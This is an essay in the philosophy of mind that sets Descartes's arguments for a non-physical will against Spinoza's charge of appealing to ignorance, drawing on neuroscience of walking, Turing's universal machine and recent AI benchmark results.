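# Does purposive behaviour require a non-physical will? The argument from ignorance from Spinoza to the present

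## What purposive behaviour is and what is in dispute

Purposive behaviour is behaviour that tends to reach a particular outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. Someone who walks round a chair to fetch a cup from a cupboard is behaving purposively. Most people would explain this by saying that the person wanted the cup, judged that the chair was in the way and decided to go round it. René Descartes (1596–1650) thought such decisions were made by a mind that occupies no space and is separate from the body. Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) answered that people who say the mind moves the body are confessing, in fine words, that they do not know the cause. Philosophers still disagree about what a decision is and how it could move the body.

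### One walk, described twice

Physically, the walk starts when light from the cupboard and the chair reaches the retina. In *Walking as a Window to the Brain*, Ortega-Robles, Treviño and colleagues (2026) divide the control of walking among several regions. The motor cortex initiates the voluntary movement, the basal ganglia (clusters of cells deep in the brain) regulate when it starts and how large it is, and the cerebellum refines its timing. Centres in the brainstem and circuits in the spinal cord called central pattern generators together produce the rhythm of the legs. According to *The neurophysiology of sensorimotor prosthetic control*, the motoneurons, which are the last nerve cells before the muscles, become active in order of size, smallest first, so that force can build gradually, and signals from the muscles return to the spinal cord and modify the next command. Meanwhile, the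 eyes supply information about obstacles and the inner ear about balance.

This account also covers the chair. In *Posterior parietal cortex estimates the relationship between object and body location*, Marigold and Drew (2017) recorded brain activity in cats that walked on a treadmill and stepped over a moving obstacle. Some cells in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, signalled how far away the obstacle was or how soon the cat would reach it. In people, the scalp recordings in *Human electrocortical dynamics while stepping over obstacles* suggest that areas in front of the motor cortex help to interrupt the stepping rhythm nearly two steps before an unexpected obstacle. Subjects in both experiments stepped over the obstacle, so the experiments match the kitchen example only roughly. The account also has a more basic gap. According to *Involvement of the reticulospinal system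 in the control of locomotion*, how the brain's motor centres control and modulate coordination in human walking remains an open question.

The other description does not mention nerves. The person wants tea, believes that the cups are in the cupboard, sees the chair, judges that it blocks the direct path and chooses to pass it on the left. People ordinarily explain one another's behaviour this way, and it works well. For example, it is enough to predict that the person will turn back if someone holds out a clean cup.

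*Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance* (Saeedpour-Parizi, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment close to the kitchen case. Twelve students walked 7.5 metres to a bookcase and picked up a cup, avoiding wooden boxes laid across the walkway. Nobody told them which side to take. Their choice depended on how far each route veered from the straight line to the cup, how near each end of the boxes was, and how wide a gap each side left. A statistical model built on these measurements predicted the side correctly about 85 per cent of the time. The students, all right-handed, generally preferred the right. The researchers also asked which way the students would go as the cup moved along the shelf, and the preference no longer held once the cup was 15 centimetres left of centre.

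The researchers use the language of judgement when they say that the walker assessed the gap, the angle and the distance, weighted them, and then selected a path. But their model contains only lengths and angles, and describes how choices vary with the layout of a room. A believer in a non-physical will can accept every number in it, because regularities in behaviour do not show what kind of thing produces them.

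### The terms of the dispute

The definition of purposive behaviour has two parts, an outcome and an adjustment, and the adjustment is mainly what distinguishes it from other movement towards an outcome. William James illustrated this in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings move towards a magnet, and Romeo towards Juliet, in as straight a line as they can. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, whereas Romeo, blocked by a wall, climbs it or finds another way, because "with the lover it is the end which is fixed". The person in the kitchen is in Romeo's position with regard to the chair.

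For James, the pursuit of ends and choice were the marks of a mind's presence. The definition used above is more cautious, since it leaves open what causes the behaviour. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding text of the study of control in animals and machines, calls behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense. A clock is orderly and was designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement does not tend towards a final condition. If the definition required a mind, we would have to settle whether the torpedo has one before we could say whether its behaviour is purposive.

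Rosenblueth and his co-authors conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and borderline cases are easy to find. One of their examples is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the eye to correct the movement. The snake aims at where the frog is, so it can adjust from one strike to the next, but it can't correct a strike once it has begun. The walk to the cupboard is a clearer case because the walker can correct it at every step.

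A *will* is the power to choose. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that people have one in the ordinary sense, since people plainly choose which cup to pick up or which route to take. The disagreement is over a *non-physical will*, which would be a power to choose that belongs to no body but still makes bodies move.

*Judgement* is accepting or rejecting an idea, such as the idea that the chair is in the way. Descartes counted it as an act of will. On his view, the walker first has the idea and then assents to it by a further act. Spinoza disagrees in the note to Part 3, Proposition 2 of the *Ethics*, part of which Lander University's *The Reading Selection from The Ethics* reprints in English. He reduces a supposedly free decision of the mind to the affirmation that an idea involves simply by being an idea. To see the chair as blocking the way is then already to judge that it does, unless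 some other idea conflicts with it. Descartes therefore has one more event to explain than Spinoza does, the act of assent.

The terms *efficient cause* and *final cause* come from Aristotle. An efficient cause starts a change, as the contraction of the calf muscles starts the foot moving. A final cause is the purpose offered to explain why something happens. In *Physics*, Aristotle gives health as the cause of walking, meaning that people walk in order to be healthy. In the kitchen example, the final cause of the walk is having the cup.

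Final causes are puzzling if they are supposed to move the body as muscles do. A person who sets off to get a cup from a cupboard does not yet have the cup, and may never have it, since the cupboard may be empty. A state of affairs that never comes about cannot make anyone cross a room. But the person already wants the cup when the walk begins, so a natural solution is to say that this desire starts the walk. The question about ends then becomes a question about efficient causes, namely what the desire is and how it acts on the legs.

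One kind of answer cites a *mechanism*, a set of parts whose interactions produce a behaviour. The spinal circuits, the motoneurons and the signals returning from the muscles form a mechanism for stepping. The rival answer cites an *irreducible mental cause*, a mental cause whose effects on behaviour could not be fully accounted for by physical causes. If the decision to pass the chair on the left is such a cause, even a complete physical record of the walker's body and surroundings would leave out something the turn depended on.

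This claim is much stronger than the everyday remark that people act on their intentions. It is also distinct from belief in a non-physical will, although the two usually go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) covers philosophers who hold one without the other. Emergentists think that new causal powers, including mental ones, appear in sufficiently complex physical things without the need for a soul. Eugene Mills has defended the view that a movement can have a non-physical mental cause in addition to a physical cause that fully accounts for it.

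Calling a cause irreducible does not by itself explain anything. James asked why, if memory is simply a basic power of the soul, we remember yesterday better than last year, and why fever and drugs revive things long forgotten. He concluded that the faculty "works under conditions", and that finding them is the psychologist's most interesting task. The same holds for a will that steers people round furniture. Saeedpour-Parizi and colleagues found that their walkers slowed markedly on the way to the boxes when the gap on each side was only 39 centimetres. Saying that the will chose to slow down does not explain why it would do so at 39 centimetres and not at 61. A defender of the non-physical will can fairly reply that the will takes account of what the person sees, but then vision supplies a good deal of the explanation.

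### Four positions

*Interactionism* is the view that a non-physical mind and a body act on each other. On this view, the body acts on the mind when the walker sees the chair, and the mind acts on the body when the walker turns left. Descartes accepted interactionism, and everyday experience supports it.

According to *materialism*, minds are bodies or products of bodies. The decision to go left is an event or activity in the brain, and it moves the legs the way one physical event causes another. Most materialists therefore still hold that the decision is a cause and reject only the idea that it comes from something non-physical.

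Spinoza defended a third view, that there is one reality under two descriptions. In the note that Lander University reprints, he says that a mental decision and a determined state of the body are "one and the same thing". People call it a decision when they consider it under the attribute of thought and a bodily state when they consider it under the attribute of extension. An attribute is a basic way of understanding reality, and extension is the attribute of being spatial. On this view, the decision does not move the legs and the brain does not produce the decision, because they are not separate things that could act on each other.

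*Epiphenomenalism* is the view that mental states are effects of events in the brain and cause nothing physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) notes that in 1874 Thomas Huxley compared mental states to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. On this view, the walker does want the cup, but the nerves move the legs to the cupboard without any help from the wanting.

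Only interactionism, at least in its usual form, implies that some physical event between the eye and the foot lacks a sufficient physical cause. The other three are compatible with *causal closure*, the thesis that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Watching the walk from outside cannot show which of the four is true, because all of them allow the same steps round the chair.

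Materialism is the most common of these views among philosophers today. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) cites a 2020 survey in which 51 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards materialism and 22 per cent towards dualism, the view that mind and body are fundamentally different. The 22 per cent does not measure belief in a non-physical will, because dualism includes epiphenomenalism, which denies that the will influences the body, and because the survey question was mainly about consciousness.

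### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Interactionists say that at least some purposive behaviour needs a non-physical cause, and adherents of the other three positions say that none does.

Whether explanation by purposes is legitimate is a separate question. "To get round the chair" is a good answer to "Why did you go left?", and giving it does not commit the speaker to a view about what decisions are made of. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the idea that purpose requires anything machines lack, but they wanted to keep the concept. They thought teleology, the study of behaviour by its ends, had fallen into discredit chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect, so they dropped that implication. Their paper shows that one can reject a non-physical cause and still explain behaviour by purposes, but it does not show what purposes add once the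 physical causes are known in detail, because they set questions of causality aside.

A third question is whether the thing that behaves is conscious. An epiphenomenalist accepts that the walker is conscious but denies that consciousness moves the walker's legs. The torpedo corrects its course whether or not it is conscious. We could therefore know whether something is conscious without knowing what causes its behaviour, so consciousness is not the subject here.

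Ignorance has had the most influence on the question of non-physical causes. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that physiologists had largely failed to explain the mechanism of voluntary action. They blamed the experiments, because stimulating the motor cortex activates the pathways to the muscles but does not set off a purpose, as deciding to lift a glass does. Physiologists know far more now, but parts of the mechanism are still unknown. Two opposed arguments start from such gaps. The first is that nobody knows a mechanism, so a mind caused the behaviour. Descartes comes close to this when he argues that no mere body could reason or converse. The second is Spinoza's retort that people say a mind caused the behaviour because they do not know the mechanism.

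## Descartes's argument that no mere body could reason or converse

Descartes explained almost everything that animals do, and much of what people do, by the arrangement of their bodies, so he did not think that every purposive movement needs a mind. He invoked the mind only to explain the rest, chiefly conversation and the ability to act sensibly in whatever situation comes up. He argues for this in Part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), and his argument depends on an estimate of how much a machine could do.

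### What Descartes left to the body

In the *Treatise on Man*, an earlier work he did not publish, Descartes imagined a machine that God had made as much like a human body as possible, but without a soul. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bête Machine Doctrine*, writes that this machine breathes, eats, walks, pursues desirable things and avoids harmful ones. If a flame burns its hand, its eyes water, its face wrinkles and it cries out. Descartes held that all this follows from the layout of its organs, just as the movements of a clock follow from its counterweights and wheels.

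He took the same view of real bodies. He wrote that swallows returning in spring work like clocks. The human heart beats without any help from the mind, and people who fall throw out their hands to protect their heads without deciding to. In his account, the sight of the fall sends "animal spirits", a very fine matter derived from the blood, into the nerves, and the arms move. Descartes pointed out that we couldn't stop this even if we tried. He put some walking, singing and even talking in the same class. He held that in deliberate movement the mind only redirects the spirits. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia pressed him to explain how a thing without size could do so.

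On this account, the body could carry out much of the walk to the cupboard by itself. A sheep behaves purposively when it runs from a wolf and swerves as the wolf swerves, yet Descartes thought that sheep had no minds.

Many of his contemporaries found this absurd. The theologian Antoine Arnauld found it incredible that light reflected from a wolf into a sheep's eyes could make the sheep flee without help from any soul. Other critics offered to bet anything that mechanics could not explain all animal behaviour. In his *Description of the Human Body*, Descartes explained why people find it hard to believe that a body can move without a soul. They notice that their will moves their limbs, so they credit the soul with every movement, and "ignorance of anatomy and mechanics" keeps them from imagining that a body has enough parts to move by itself. Spinoza later made much the same criticism of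 Descartes.

### The two tests

Descartes then proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine that looked like one and copied human actions as closely as was practical.

One of Descartes's tests was conversation. He allowed that a machine might utter suitable words, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words in enough different ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. He argued that this ability does not depend on having the right organs, since parrots can pronounce words but do not converse, while people who are born deaf and cannot speak invent signs. In 1668 his follower Géraud de Cordemoy set a stricter test. According to Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Cordemoy looked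 for signs that had no necessary connection with the speaker's own state and that gave Cordemoy new ideas related to what he was already thinking.

The other test is action. A machine might do some things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others, and the failures would reveal that it was not acting from understanding. Descartes gives his reason in a passage that *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* prints in English. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

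1. Reason is a "universal instrument", which is useful in every kind of situation.
2. A bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. So a machine could act well in every situation of life only if it contained an arrangement for every action that those situations call for.
4. It is "morally impossible" for one machine to contain that many arrangements.
5. So no machine acts in every situation as reason makes people act.
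6. People do act in that way.
7. So people are not merely machines, and their reason is not an arrangement of organs.

The weak point is step 4, where Descartes claims only a "moral" impossibility. He called something morally certain if it was certain enough for ordinary life, even though God's absolute power might make it false, and the translation Newman uses has "for all practical purposes impossible". Step 4 is therefore an estimate that life demands more arrangements than a body could hold, and Descartes knew neither number. In the *Treatise on Man* he had even told his readers to expect a greater variety of movements from a machine made by God than he could imagine. To prove his conclusion, he would have had to show that something about matter rules out reasoning however the parts are arranged, and he does not attempt this in Part V.

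Descartes gave a different argument for a non-physical mind in Part IV of the *Discourse*. He found that he could suppose he had no body but could not suppose that he did not exist, and he concluded that his whole nature was to think. Newman notes that Descartes claimed metaphysical certainty for this conclusion and a lower grade of certainty for Part V. The Part IV argument doesn't depend on what machines can do, but it starts from each thinker's own case, whereas the tests start from behaviour anyone can observe.

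### Why a clock's accuracy does not count

Some animals outdo us at particular tasks. The essayist Michel de Montaigne had taken this as evidence that they reason, because he thought richer results implied richer faculties. Descartes concluded instead that they lack reason. If their superior skill came from reason, he argued, they would have more of it than we do and would surpass us in everything, yet the same animals do badly at many other tasks. Nobody thinks a clock is wise, although it measures time more accurately than a person can, because it is made only of wheels and springs.

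Newman illustrates the point with a wasp that Descartes never discussed. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of a burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. This looks like foresight, but if someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In one trial it repeated this forty times. A creature reasoning about how to get a cricket into a burrow would surely have skipped the inspection at some point.

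The clock comparison is the best part of Descartes's case, and it still works against hasty claims about machines. A pocket calculator's speed is not evidence of reason. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced in 2026 with Claude, an AI model, would not by itself have persuaded Descartes, who wanted to see a breadth of abilities. People's abilities are uneven too, and a good mathematician may be a bad cook. Descartes can reply that people, unlike the wasp, cope at least passably with most of the situations they meet.

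Newman thinks the tests were meant only to expose mechanisms of this kind. On this reading, Descartes accepted that a complex enough machine could imitate reasoned behaviour, so passing a test shows nothing, although failing one shows that the behaviour is mechanical. Most commentators think Descartes held that some human behaviour is beyond any machine. A letter of 1646 supports them, since Descartes writes there that speech is the only outward action that can show that a body contains a soul with thoughts. Newman considers the letter too brief to settle the matter. If Newman is right, conversational machines do not refute Descartes, but other people's conversation doesn't prove that they have a non-physical mind either, and steps 6 and 7 must be removed from the argument.

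### Judgement as an act of free will

The tests are about understanding, but Descartes thought a mind also contributes a will. In the Fourth Meditation, from his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he asks how a mind created by God can make mistakes, and he answers by separating having an idea from assenting to it. The intellect only presents ideas and asserts nothing, so the error does not arise there. The will affirms an idea, denies it or holds back. The intellect is limited, but the will can assent to anything, and mistakes happen when it assents to ideas that the intellect grasps only dimly. Descartes's remedy is to withhold assent until the idea is clear.

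Descartes thought that a free will follows what the intellect clearly understands rather than choosing at random. When he saw that he must exist because he was thinking, he could not help judging this to be true. Yet he denied that any external force compelled him. He explained that great clarity in his intellect had led to a strong inclination in his will. He ranked indifference, the state of having no reason to go one way rather than another, as the lowest grade of freedom. The walker who clearly sees the chair and assents to the idea that it is in the way is therefore free, although the assent was never in doubt.

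Descartes supports his claim that we have this power by noting that we do not feel an external force determining us when we affirm or deny something. This is a fair description of what deciding is like, but a cause inside the brain need not feel like an external force, or like anything, so the experience cannot show that the assent has no physical cause. The behavioural tests therefore matter a good deal to his case.

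### Machines that converse and explore

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers have turned them into chatbots that answer open-ended questions, including follow-ups about their own answers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, observe that such models appear to do what Descartes considered "not conceivable". In their experiment, a model impersonated more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science and responded to 30 statements about whether science describes reality. Its answers differed from the real people's by only a few per cent on average. The ordinary use of chatbots is better evidence against Descartes, because a conversation is much more demanding than a questionnaire. Chatbots make mistakes, but Descartes's standard was what the dullest people can do.

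Descartes's defenders might say that to pass his test, a machine has to answer *because* it grasps the meaning. Whether machines understand anything is a further question, but if the test requires understanding, nobody can apply it just by listening to the answers.

The action test is harder to carry out, since no experiment can cover every situation in life. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, covers a small part of that range by putting a system into unfamiliar, abstract, turn-based environments without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the system has to explore, work out the goal, model how the environment behaves, and correct its plans as it learns more. People can solve all the environments. The Decoder reported that every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

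By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on an adapted setup and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the adapted one also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup, with 81.2 per cent, in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms. For Descartes's purposes the adapted setup seems fairer, because people do not lose their train of thought between moves.

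Some models do poorly, including Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026, which scores 2.82 per cent in the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scores 0.42 per cent. Evidently a language model can converse well and still fail almost completely in an unfamiliar environment. Descartes would have recognised this uneven ability, but he expected a machine to fail the test of conversation too.

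Marcus (2026), responding to an earlier version of the model in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called its ARC-AGI results impressive but suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. His caution is reasonable because these environments cover far less than all the contingencies of life. Still, Descartes's reasoning implies that a machine will fail wherever nobody has given it the arrangement that the action requires. The models solved environments for which nobody had given them a specific solution, so his reasoning is flawed as well as his prediction.

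### One machine, many arrangements

Descartes's mistake was to assume that a machine needs a new part for each new movement, as clocks and fountains generally do. In 1937 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that this is not true of machines in general. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026) quotes his claim that a "single machine" can compute any computable sequence.

Turing's universal machine has a fixed set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. To make it do the work of another machine, one writes a coded description of that machine on the tape. The universal machine looks up in the description what the other machine would do next, does it, and repeats. Its parts stay the same, and only the symbols change. Ordinary computers work on this principle, within the limits of their memory, so the same device can play chess and translate letters.

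Stored symbols also allow an enormous number of arrangements. A row of *n* switches, each on or off, has 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings. With 300 switches that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, far more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A modern memory chip holds billions of such switches.

A defender of Descartes might answer that a computer does need a particular arrangement for each action, namely the state of its memory at that moment. This reply only moves the error from step 2 to step 4. If an "arrangement" is a built-in part, step 2 is false, because one set of parts can produce indefinitely many actions. If it is a passing state of those parts, step 2 may be true, but step 4 is unsupported, because a small machine can pass through more states than anyone could count. Nobody has to install each arrangement by hand, either. Descartes remarked that a dog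 whipped a few times to the sound of a violin would afterwards run away from the music, so he knew that a body could acquire new dispositions from experience.

Turing's result removes Descartes's grounds for thinking a reasoning machine practically impossible. It doesn't prove that a machine can reason, because it covers only what is computable, and acting sensibly might have turned out not to be computable. The conversational models and the ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence that machines can do much of what Descartes thought they could not.

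### Speech that its situation does not cause

The linguist Noam Chomsky has defended part of Descartes's argument while accepting everything that Turing showed. He focuses on what he calls the "creative aspect of language use", meaning ordinary talk, not poetry. Carchidi lists its three features. Speech is *unbounded*, because there is no limit to the different things people can say. It is *stimulus-free*, because circumstances may prompt a remark but do not determine what it will be. And it is *appropriate*, because other people recognise it as fitting the occasion.

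A computational system in the brain could explain unboundedness, since a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many sentences. Chomsky's followers study that system, but they do not claim to explain how a speaker comes to say something suitable out of everything the rules allow. If remarks followed fixed causes, the argument goes, they would not be stimulus-free, and if they were random, they would not be appropriate. Carchidi concludes that the phenomenon as a whole is scientifically intractable. Chomsky treats language as a biological capacity, so this view is not a belief in souls, and one proposed explanation for the mystery is that human intelligence has limits.

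*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* applies the idea to current AI. It distinguishes *productivity*, the power to make new structures from given elements, from *creativity*, the use of that power in ways that fit a situation without being caused by it. It argues that language models have only productivity, because they produce nothing without an input and their output is a function of that input. The paper extends this argument to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, people have to register their agents and direct them to post, and a timer prompts the agents to return. A human being, by contrast, can talk about anything at any time. In the title's words, people are "incited and inclined" to speak "but not impelled", which is close to what Descartes said about the will's assent to a clear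 idea.

This improves on the *Discourse* because it does not predict that machines will fail at any particular task. Its central factual claim is also sound. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained speech as a response to stimuli, and Chomsky objected in 1959 that we can't identify the stimulus until we have heard the response. Someone looking at a red chair may say "red" or "chair", or may mention an aunt who used to own one like it, and we can't predict which from a list of the objects in the room.

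But this shows only that a speaker's surroundings do not determine what the speaker says. The surroundings might still do so together with the state of the speaker's brain, which carries the effects of a lifetime of experience. The paper discusses internal causes and replies that even a complete map of the physiology would not explain why a remark fits its context. That may be right about what a good explanation requires, but a remark can have a sufficient cause even if knowing the cause would not help us understand why the remark is appropriate. The paper says that human speech does not appear determined, since it is stimulus-free and "no reason has been offered to believe otherwise". This shows only that determining causes have not yet been identified. To show that there are none would require further evidence, such as evidence that two speakers in exactly the same physical state and the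 same surroundings can say different things.

The comparison with machines is also uneven, because it contrasts how easily we can predict that a language model will respond to a prompt with how hard it is to predict what a person will say. The gap narrows if we ask the same question of both. Most people who hear a question answer it, and nobody can predict the content of a model's answer from the prompt alone, without its internal settings. We know that those settings and the prompt produce the answer because people built the system and can inspect it, whereas nobody built the brain and physiologists can inspect it only in part. Some of the contrast between the free speaker and the impelled machine may therefore reflect how much more we know about the machine.

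In the paper's defence, a critic who insists that every remark must have a sufficient physical cause is also going beyond what anyone has observed about speech, and has to support that claim with evidence from elsewhere. But even if some remarks had no cause at all, that wouldn't help Descartes, who held that the mind causes them. The argument would have to show that these remarks lack only a sufficient physical cause, and that a non-physical will supplies what is missing. The paper mentions "person-causation" as something one might posit but doesn't develop it, and it grants that a scientific explanation of ordinary speech may yet be found.

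## Spinoza's reply that "the mind did it" confesses ignorance

The second proposition in Part 3 of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) states that the body cannot make the mind think and the mind cannot make the body move or rest. Spinoza believed he had proved this from his general theory of reality. But in a note to the proposition, he remarks that people are too firmly convinced that the body moves at the mind's command to consider the question calmly unless experience confirms the answer. The first half of the note therefore appeals to experience, and readers can follow it without accepting the proof.

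Descartes had already appealed to experience for the opposite view. *El cuerpo, el artificio, los sonámbulos* (Lomba Falcón, 2016) quotes a 1643 letter in which he told Princess Elisabeth that the intellect grasps the union of soul and body only obscurely, while the senses make it very clear. Descartes added that people who never philosophise have no doubt that the soul moves the body. Spinoza answers that experience teaches much less than this.

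### The argument in steps

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody has yet learned from experience what a body can and cannot do by the laws of physical nature alone.
2. To know that an action is beyond the body's power, one would have to know that limit.
3. So nobody knows that any particular action needs a mind to direct the body.
4. Nobody knows by what means a mind moves a body, how much motion it can give, or how fast it can make the body move.
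5. Someone who names a cause without knowing any of these things has not explained the action.
6. So people who say that an action comes from the mind have not explained it, and are in effect admitting that they are "ignorant of the cause".

Spinoza states steps 1, 4 and 6. In R. H. M. Elwes's English translation of step 6, people who say the mind caused an action are either using "words without meaning" or confessing their ignorance in fine phrases. In the Latin, which Lomba Falcón prints, Spinoza makes both charges, saying that these people do not know what they are saying and are only confessing their ignorance. He adds that they do not wonder at their ignorance, presumably because they think they already have the answer.

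Step 1 was the informed view at the time. Andrault (2017) reports in *O que pode o corpo?* that Spinoza owned several standard works on anatomy and in the early 1660s attended dissections by Nicolaus Steno, one of the best anatomists in Europe. Steno was cutting up animal brains daily in Leiden to find where sensation ends and movement begins. He later told an audience that anyone seeking solid knowledge would find nothing satisfying in anything written about the brain.

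Andrault argues that Spinoza expected the science of bodies to be able, in principle, to explain everything that bodies do. On this reading, Spinoza was complaining that people attribute an action to the mind whenever they don't know how the body could produce it. Some modern readers take step 1 in nearly the opposite way, as a tribute to the body's mysterious and limitless powers.

Step 2 is too strong, because nobody needs a complete anatomy to know that people can't fly by flapping their arms. But Spinoza's argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody has found a limit on the body that rules out the actions people credit to the mind. Descartes's estimate of how many arrangements a body could hold did not establish such a limit, so step 3 holds at least against him.

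Step 5 is open to a similar complaint. A doctor in 1900 who said that aspirin had relieved a headache could not have explained how, since pharmacologists worked that out only in the 1970s, but the patient still learned something. Similarly, we learn from "she went left because she decided to" that nobody pushed her and that she didn't stumble, so "words without meaning" is an exaggeration. Yet the doctor could have said how much aspirin to take and how soon it would work. Spinoza puts roughly the same questions, about quantity and speed, to people who believe that a mind moves the body, and they had no comparable answers. Adding that the decision was non-physical does not make the everyday remark "she decided to" any more informative.

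### Animals and sleepwalkers

Spinoza also offers positive evidence about what bodies can do. Animals do many things that far surpass human ingenuity, he says, and sleepwalkers do many things they would not dare to do awake. He thinks these cases show that the body, by the laws of its own nature, can do much that amazes its own mind. If so, people have reason to distrust their feeling of certainty that an action must have needed a mind.

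The example of animals is effective against Descartes, who thought them mindless and so had to grant that a mere body can outdo human cleverness at some tasks. But Spinoza could not use the example to describe his own view, because he thought all individual things are animate to some degree, as Andrault points out. The example also would not have persuaded admirers of animals such as Montaigne, who would have explained the behaviour by the animal's reason.

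Sleepwalkers make a better example because they are human. Suppose a man gets up in the night, unlocks a door, climbs a staircase without tripping and remembers nothing in the morning. His behaviour is purposive, and if he had been awake, everyone would have attributed it to his will. Sleepwalking is therefore fair evidence that complex purposive behaviour can occur without the kind of conscious decision that a person remembers and reports.

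Sleepwalking isn't evidence that no mind was at work, since the sleepwalker's mind may have been directing the body and kept no memory of it. Spinoza's own theory requires some mental activity here, because he holds that the body's active and passive states always go together with the mind's. Descartes could also have answered that neither a bird building a nest nor a man climbing stairs in his sleep clearly shows the ability to cope with whatever comes up.

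### The body that lies inert

Spinoza imagines his opponents replying that they know from experience that the mind moves the body, even if they don't know how. This is a reasonable reply to step 5. Their first piece of evidence is the feeling that it is up to the mind alone whether we speak or stay silent, which Spinoza answers by asking why people feel free. Their second is that the body lies inert whenever the mind is unfit to think.

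He answers that experience supports the converse just as well. When the body is at rest in sleep, the mind loses the power of thinking it has when awake. Even awake, people think better about a given subject at some times than at others, and he believes this depends on how ready the body is to form an image of it.

Experience, then, shows only that the mind and body become active and inactive together. The mind might be moving the body, the body might be affecting the mind, or both. Spinoza's own view, that neither acts on the other, also fits this observation. His opponents picked the explanation they already believed. But his reply does not count against interactionism, because interactionists would expect a sleeping body to make the mind dull.

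### Could a body build a temple?

Buildings and paintings raise a harder objection than a walk round a chair. Spinoza's opponents say that nobody could derive the causes of such things from the laws of physical nature alone, and that no human body could build a temple unless a mind guided it. This objection is harder because builders work for years towards something that does not yet exist, and the order of their thousands of movements makes sense only in light of a plan.

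Spinoza's opponents want to know what makes a mason's hammer blows follow one another so that a temple results. Andrault quotes a passage on the act of striking from Part 4 of the *Ethics* (the note to Proposition 59). Considered physically, a man raises his arm, closes his fist and brings the whole arm down with force, and Spinoza says we can understand his power to do this from the structure of the human body. A mason's hammer blow is much the same, so the difficulty lies in the sequence of blows rather than in each separate movement.

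Spinoza repeats that his opponents do not know what a body can do, and he reminds them of the sleepwalkers. He then adds his best point, that the human body is far more intricate than anything human skill has produced. People judge what bodies can do from the machines they have seen, and in the seventeenth century those were mostly clocks, mills and fountains. Descartes had complained about ignorance of anatomy, and Spinoza in effect extends that complaint to the movements Descartes had attributed to the soul.

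The human body is also a counterexample to the idea that intricate order always comes from a human plan, since it is more elaborate than a temple and no human mind guided its construction. Many of Spinoza's readers would have replied that God planned it. To answer them, he needs his argument in the Appendix to Part 1 against explaining nature by God's purposes.

Finally, Spinoza recalls that infinitely many things follow from nature, whichever attribute we consider it under. As Lomba Falcón observes, this takes the note back from experience to the basic principles of Spinoza's system. It won't persuade anyone who doubts those principles. Infinitely many things could also follow from nature without everything following, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but 3 is not among them. Spinoza's full principle is that nature produces everything an infinite intellect can conceive, which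 would need a separate defence.

None of this explains how a body builds a temple. Spinoza had a promising starting point in his postulate, at the beginning of Part 3, that the human body can retain traces of the objects that have affected it. A builder's body might carry traces of temples the builder has seen, and these could help determine which stone the hands pick up next. Spinoza does not develop the idea in the note, and the anatomy of his day would have given him little help.

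### The stone that fell from the roof

In the Appendix to Part 1, Spinoza describes people who believe that everything in nature happens for a purpose. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they say it fell in order to kill him, because God willed it. Otherwise, they ask, how could so many circumstances have come together by chance?

You may answer that the wind was blowing and the man was walking that way. They ask why the wind was blowing and the man was walking there at that moment. You say that the sea had begun to toss the day before, while the weather was still calm, and that a friend had invited the man. They ask why the sea was tossing and why the friend had invited him for that day. The questions continue until you take refuge in the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

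Spinoza jokes that these people have invented a new form of proof. In a reduction to the impossible, one assumes the opposite of what one wants to prove and derives a contradiction from it. They assume that God did not aim the stone, but derive only a question that nobody can answer. Spinoza held that every finite thing is caused by another finite thing, without end, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* notes, he admitted that finite minds cannot follow the whole series. The questioner can therefore always reach a question that nobody can answer, whether or not God aimed the stone.

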